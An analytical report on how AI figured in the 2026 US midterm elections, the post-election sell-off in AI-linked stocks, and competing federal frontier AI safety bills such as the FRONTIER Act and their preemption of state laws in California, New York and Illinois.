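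If 1 percent of all voters switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of AI, the Democrat's margin would improve by two percentage points. A shift that size could decide a close race, but it could not explain a national wave. The effect would be smaller if many of those voters already planned to vote for Democrats.

Politicians acted as if AI mattered more to voters than the polls suggest. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democratic House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, just ahead of crime. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers. Campaigns can misjudge voters, but they had a strong reason to spend money on messages they believed would work.

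Republicans also campaigned on opposition to the AI industry. A super PAC backed by President Trump attacked Democrats over their ties to data centers, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Because both parties did so, it is harder to credit that opposition for one party's victory.

Concerns about AI and prices can also overlap. A voter who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill may tell a pollster that the economy is the most important issue. Hashim and colleagues think AI contributed to wider concerns about power bills, jobs and corruption, all of which favored Democrats. The evidence best supports Hashim's conclusion after the vote that AI did not seem to have decided people's choices outside certain local races and ballot measures.

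The results therefore give Trahan's claim of a mandate only limited support. None of these questions was about whether Congress should override state AI laws or whether developers should have to test their models. Voters elected a Congress that is more likely to regulate AI, but most did so for other reasons.

### The sell-off of November 5

Investors at first welcomed the election results. On Wednesday, November 4, the Dow Jones index rose 3 percent, its best performance after a midterm election in 44 years (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). But shares in companies that supply data centers were already falling. Vistra, a power company, lost 14 percent, and Vertiv, which makes data center equipment, lost 13 percent.

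The losses spread on Thursday, when the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, its worst day since April 2025. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the exchange's biggest companies, lost $2.5 trillion in market value. Gioino put the loss for all American stocks at roughly $3 trillion by Thursday afternoon.

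Much of the concern was about Texas, where Google, Meta, Oracle and OpenAI have invested heavily in data centers. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned on a temporary data center moratorium and an end to some tax incentives. KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market* describes her victory as key to the sell-off.

Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums on construction could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data center capacity, Hashim reports. UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30 percent of the capacity expected to be added in 2028. Neither bank predicted that all of this capacity would be lost. A company blocked in one place can wait out a short moratorium or build elsewhere, though both cost money.

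### What were investors afraid of?

Nam (2026) reports in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* that investors feared a crackdown on both AI and data centers. Limits on data center construction would mainly hurt businesses that sell chips, power and equipment to data centers, while safety rules for frontier models would first affect the companies that develop them.

| Company | Main connection to AI | Change on November 5 |
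|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips | Down 17 percent |
| Nebius | Rents out computing power | Down 15 percent |
| CoreWeave | Rents out computing power | Down 10 percent |
| Nvidia | Chips | Down 9 percent |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | Down 7.4 percent |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and AI products | Down 3.6 percent |
| Alphabet (Google) | Frontier models and cloud computing | Down 2.2 percent |

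The pattern fits a fear of construction limits much better than a fear of safety rules. Google would have to comply with any serious frontier safety law, yet it lost far less than companies that make chips or power equipment. Its shares had risen on Wednesday, along with those of Amazon and Meta. According to KSL, investors thought at first that new restrictions might save these companies money on data centers.

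Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at JonesTrading, told Reuters that the "slowdown of the data center buildout" was the theme that would last, especially because Democrats had won so many governorships.

The evidence is limited because Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet publicly traded, so they had no share prices that could directly show how investors expected safety rules to affect them. Shares in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also has an AI division, fell 9 percent, but the company's value depends on much besides AI models. Some of the fall in chip stocks might also reflect fear that a strict safety law could slow the training of new models and so reduce demand for chips.

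Investors also had worries unrelated to regulation. The Nasdaq's fall of nearly 12 percent from its October 6 record implies that it was already about 8 percent below that record on Election Day. Interest rates had risen late in the summer, making it harder for companies such as CoreWeave to borrow. Investors also doubted that AI would earn enough to justify its enormous cost. Qualcomm had just reported disappointing results, and its shares dropped 9.5 percent on Thursday. The election seems to have triggered a large fall in stocks that were already vulnerable.

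Some investors did not think a slower buildout would be bad. Ed Yardeni, who runs a research firm, called the construction boom "too frenzied and speculative" and wanted air let out of the AI bubble before it burst. Keith Lerner of Truist, an investment adviser, considered the week's moves a knee-jerk reaction.

A fall in share prices also doesn't reduce economic output by the same amount. For example, if moratoriums eliminated 45 percent of the extra data center spending in Jason Furman's simulation and the effects scaled in proportion, GDP would be about 0.14 percent lower, or 0.27 percent lower if AI stocks also lost 45 percent of their gains. That loss would be real, but small compared with the trillions of dollars in the headlines.

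The sell-off supports one version of the economic argument, that state and local governments can deter AI investment by blocking construction. It provides little evidence that laws making developers publish safety plans or report incidents have the same effect. New York and Illinois had both enacted such laws by July, and the Nasdaq still reached record highs in September and October.

The White House's campaign against state rules did not match investors' concerns. The legislation that President Trump requested from Congress in December 2025 was to override state frontier safety laws, which had caused no visible alarm in the market. It was to spare most state laws on data center infrastructure, including many of the rules that investors feared most.

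## The federal safety bill: from the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The new Democratic majorities will inherit a bipartisan AI safety bill that has already changed twice. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. On July 23 they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower but permanent ban. On November 19, sixteen days after the election, Trahan announced a revision that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

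### The June draft

Three Republicans and three Democrats released the 269-page draft, which covered model safety, cybersecurity and AI's effects on workers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year to publish safety frameworks. Violations of the draft's safety rules could have cost up to $1 million a day.

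The draft also relied on private auditors, called independent verification organizations. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that these auditors would have audited OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. In a question-and-answer document, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private auditors are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

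The draft would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, a basis in statute, so a later administration could not have abolished it without Congress's approval. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft "formally establishes" the center and directs it to write voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security.

The draft's preemption clause covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. The White House had drawn a similar line in its March framework, which called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Trahan's office acknowledged that the clause would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries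 of their training data, and part of another California law, on watermarks.

Trahan's office preferred to say that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call found no difference in the text between federalizing a law and preempting it. The term had some basis, because the draft would have let state attorneys general enforce the new federal rules.

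### Objections to the draft

Safety groups liked parts of the draft but thought it took too much power from the states. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it worse than nothing as written because its preemption was so sweeping.

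Unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft too, and Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a party split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

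The White House made its own proposal that month to trade preemption of state AI laws for online safety laws. This partly answered Senator Marsha Blackburn's complaint that the 2025 moratorium came without federal protections. It did much less for people worried about frontier models. States would have given up one kind of protection to get another, since a law about what children see online does not require a developer to report that a model has escaped.

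### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan dropped most of the draft's other subjects and introduced its frontier safety rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
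| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model, and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework, annual compliance audit, registration and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

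The tiers deal with two complaints about earlier laws. A start-up that has spent less than $1 billion on AI would have to publish reports on its models and disclose incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an auditor. A company that has spent billions but has few customers could reach the middle tier, although New York's revenue test would exclude it. A company with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

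If the framework and audit cost an illustrative $10 million a year, a company that only just qualified as large would pay the equivalent of about 3 percent of its AI development spending. Most companies in the middle tier would spend more on AI, so they would pay a smaller share.

The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds as computing gets cheaper, but it could not lower them. This addresses David Sacks's objection to the fixed threshold in Anthropic's draft, but not the opposite risk that better methods will let someone train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

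The reports on new models would resemble the "model cards" that developers already publish. They would cover each model's intended uses, its restrictions, the results of tests for catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Large developers would have to follow their safety frameworks, as California's SB 53 requires. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having a new under secretary of commerce set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

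The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is also broader than California's. It includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and any "loss of control" of a model, even if nobody is hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of learning enough about it, whereas California officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the sponsors cut the deadline from 15 days in the June draft.

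The sponsors also removed the draft's protections for whistleblowers. An employee could report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill would not stop the company from firing that employee afterward. The protections matter because employees may be the first people outside management to know that a company's report is false.

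### Verifiers and emergency orders

Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. For very large developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were good enough, and report at least every six months. The department could revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence from the AI industry.

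The verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This brings the economic argument into the safety test. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage would be $10 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would reject that gamble, particularly if the company got the profits and other people bore the risk. The verifier would also have to guess at both the benefits and the risk.

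The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would not have to weigh the model's benefits. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the danger remained. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke an order willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

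Anthropic's October draft would have required the government to persuade a court before blocking a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary block a model first, and a court could later overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The two orders could hold a model back for 135 days without renewal. That is a long time when Chinese developers are only months behind, but the power would apply only to models that officials believed were close to contributing to a disaster.

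### What section 9(b) would override

Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Four savings clauses would preserve:

- general laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules for the businesses and people who use AI, as long as they put no duties on developers over how they build or release models;
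- laws that protect minors from AI harms;
- rules for a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

The clause would leave Colorado's rules for businesses that use AI in hiring or lending largely intact. It would still allow the child protection plans proposed in Utah's failed HB 286 but would block that bill's safety frameworks. The sponsors aimed the clause at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

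The wording is less precise than that aim. "New" might mean duties that states adopt after the federal law, which would leave SB 53 in force, or any duty that goes beyond existing general law. The clause on incidents covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," not only catastrophes. It might therefore override a state rule requiring the developer of a medical chatbot to report injuries to patients. ARI raised the same concern about laws that protect patients and consumers.

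ARI also objected to the timing. The ban on state rules would start immediately and never expire, while the federal system would take years to build. Suppose the bill became law on July 1, 2027:

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | States stop enforcing their rules in the three areas |
| Late December 2027 | Deadline for the Commerce Department to set minimum framework rules and open a channel for incident reports |
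| July 1, 2028 | Deadline for large developers to publish frameworks and hire their first auditors |
| July 1, 2029 | Deadline for very large developers to hire a licensed verifier, if the department licenses the first one in July 2028 |

For up to six months, a developer might not have to tell any government about a dangerous incident. The department could also miss its deadlines, as it did with the list of "onerous" state laws. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the under secretary who would do nearly all of this work. Delaying preemption until the federal rules took effect would solve most of the problem and add little burden for companies, since they already comply with the state laws.

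Some critics of the June draft nevertheless supported the FRONTIER Act. In a statement from Trahan's office, reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser called it the "strongest" AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and neither had acted on it by September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

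### Trahan's move to a floor

On September 16, a coalition of safety and consumer groups asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

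Trahan adopted the floor two months later. She released only a summary of what her office called "her updated" act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The text was still unpublished on November 29, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the updated bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place.

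The election probably made this easier. In June, Trahan needed a Republican House to pass the bill, and Republican leaders wanted preemption. From January, her party will control the House, and many of its members disliked the preemption clause from the start. The coalition's letter shows that pressure for a floor began before the election, so it was not the only cause.

Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" than a federal floor. SB 53 is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on incident reporting, giving developers 15 days instead of 72 hours, but it protects whistleblowers and the FRONTIER Act does not. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might strike down all of SB 53 or none of it. Comparing them one provision at a time would be fairer to the states, but companies would have to wait for judges to decide which provisions still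 applied.

### How three state laws would fare

The table shows the likely effect of each version on the main frontier safety laws. The last column assumes that Trahan's revision keeps the duties in the July bill and that courts compare laws one provision at a time.

| State law | June draft | July bill | November floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Rules on developers suspended for three years | Frameworks, model reports and incident reports overridden permanently, but whistleblower protections probably survive | Stricter parts survive, and the 15-day reporting deadline gives way to 72 hours |
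| New York's RAISE Act | Same | Frameworks, incident reports and registration overridden permanently | Stricter parts survive, though its 72-hour deadline adds nothing to the federal one |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same | Annual audits overridden permanently | Audits survive for companies that the federal audit rule does not reach |

The size thresholds produce some odd results. Suppose two companies have each trained a frontier model. Northfield earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. Eastbrook earns $30 million a year but has spent $2 billion.

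| Rules in force | Northfield | Eastbrook |
|---|---|---|
| The three state laws, from 2028 | Safety framework and annual audit | Neither |
| June draft | Federal safety framework | No framework |
| July bill | Neither | Federal framework and annual audit |
| November floor | State framework and audit | Federal framework and annual audit |

The July bill would free Northfield from both federal and state rules. Its spending would be too low for the federal requirements to apply, but section 9(b) would stop states from imposing theirs, because the ban protects AI developers of every size. Northfield would then have almost no standard to meet, although supporters of preemption promise companies a single one. Congress could avoid this by overriding state rules only for developers that have to meet the equivalent federal ones.

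A federal floor closes the gap but leaves companies subject to differing state laws. For frontier safety, the extra cost should be modest because the three state laws overlap so much, but it could grow if more states wrote their own versions. Companies would also lack certainty, because any state could tighten its rules later.

### The rival bills

The FRONTIER Act competes with several bills, most of which would give the federal government more power over models than states have claimed. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) on the same day that Trahan's revision came out, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several earlier proposals, and the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published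 another in July.

| Bill | Sponsors | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Commerce Department regulator that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Republican and Democratic senators | Energy Department program to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
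| Lieu-Moran bill | Democratic and Republican representatives | "Kill switch" for powerful models, and federal power to order a shutdown |
| Warner bill | Democratic senator | AI Risk Board, with models covered according to their dangerous abilities |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill | Republican and Democratic senators | Unpublished as of mid-September, but based on an earlier bill on innovation and accountability |

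In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rank the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act as the strongest so far and the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". A year earlier, House leaders were trying to ban state enforcement altogether.

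The argument that oversight slows growth applies most strongly to the MONITOR Act, which would require a company to get permission for each release. A slow or understaffed office could therefore delay every American model, including harmless ones. The FRONTIER Act would let releases go ahead unless the government intervenes. A supporter of licensing would reply that an emergency order may come too late, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

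### The economic argument against a federal floor

Republican leaders still cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that AI companies "can self-regulate" and that under a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China". But the FRONTIER Act does not impose a moratorium. Its report on each model and yearly audit need not delay a release, and only its emergency power could stop one.

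The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, with about $561 billion of that coming from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

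Even if those assumptions were right, the estimate would have little bearing on the FRONTIER Act. Adoption means hospitals, banks and other businesses using AI, and the July bill would have left most state laws on that use in place. The laws it would have overridden apply to a small number of developers. To get most of the $600 billion, Congress would have to preempt the kinds of laws that protect workers, patients and borrowers, which the Senate refused to do in 2025.

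CCIA wants one national rulebook, so a federal minimum that states can exceed gives it little of what it wants. Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the July bill, and CCIA was not among them. The large developers may be easier to satisfy because they already follow the state laws, and some of their leaders have asked for stricter federal rules than Congress has passed.

### Votes in the new Congress

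The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI. Democrats could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, since early estimates put their majority at up to 261 of 435 seats.

A federal safety law would be harder to pass in the Senate than in the House. The table uses the early estimates of 54 to 56 Democratic senators and 261 Democratic representatives, and assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the law.

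| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 to 6 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 to 13 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 29 |

An override would need the votes of about one in six House Republicans and about one in four Senate Republicans. In the House, that means 29 Republicans if Democrats win 261 seats, and one more for each seat below that. Only five House Republicans had put their names to the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act or the Lieu-Moran bill. Many Republicans might support a bill in committee and still refuse to override a veto by their own party's president.

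Congress overrode Trump once in his first term, enacting the annual defense bill over his veto on January 1, 2021, after votes of 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Members of both parties had strong reasons to pass that bill whatever the president thought. An AI law attached to the defense bill could benefit from the same support, though its opponents would probably call it a poison pill, as Democrats did when Republicans tried to attach preemption in 2025.

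The election also made preemption harder to pass. When Republicans held 53 Senate seats, a bill to override state laws needed seven votes from outside the party. If they hold 44 to 46, it will need 14 to 16. Jung had argued in June that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise even with White House support.

### Would Trump sign a safety law?

Trump's public statements suggest he would veto the bill. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A federal floor would leave in place the state laws he has spent a year attacking. The July bill would also limit his own power, because the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the commerce secretary's emergency orders.

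His administration's actions are less hostile than his language. It has set up voluntary tests of the most capable models and persuaded six companies to promise audits. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If developers have to pay for audits anyway, a law requiring audits would add less to their costs, and the White House would find it harder to argue that audits slow growth.

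A federal bill could also give Trump the single national standard he has asked Congress for since November 2025, and only Congress can give him one that lasts. He might accept audits and incident reports if the bill also barred states from setting stricter frontier safety rules. He would have less reason to sign a bill that let states go further, unless a serious accident or pressure from the AI companies changed the politics.

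Sponsors could therefore seek the president's signature with a ceiling narrow enough to keep Democratic support, or keep the floor and seek enough Republican votes to override a veto. Trahan's summer bill looked like the first approach, and her November revision looks like the second. She could also be starting with a floor so that she has something to trade later.

A bargain would depend heavily on how strong the federal rules were. Senator Maria Cantwell, who helped lead the fight against the 2025 moratorium, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, so she might accept it with a strong one. Senator Ted Cruz, who wrote that moratorium, said in September that the question was whether "we get bipartisan agreement". Preemption that covered only companies facing equivalent federal rules, and began only when those rules took effect, would answer the best objections to the July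 bill, but California, New York and Illinois would still have to trust a Commerce Department that reports to Trump.

Without such a deal, a veto or a Senate filibuster would leave the state laws in force. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. New York's law and parts of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, before the new Congress meets. Every month that developers comply without obvious harm will make it harder to argue that the rules are too costly to keep.
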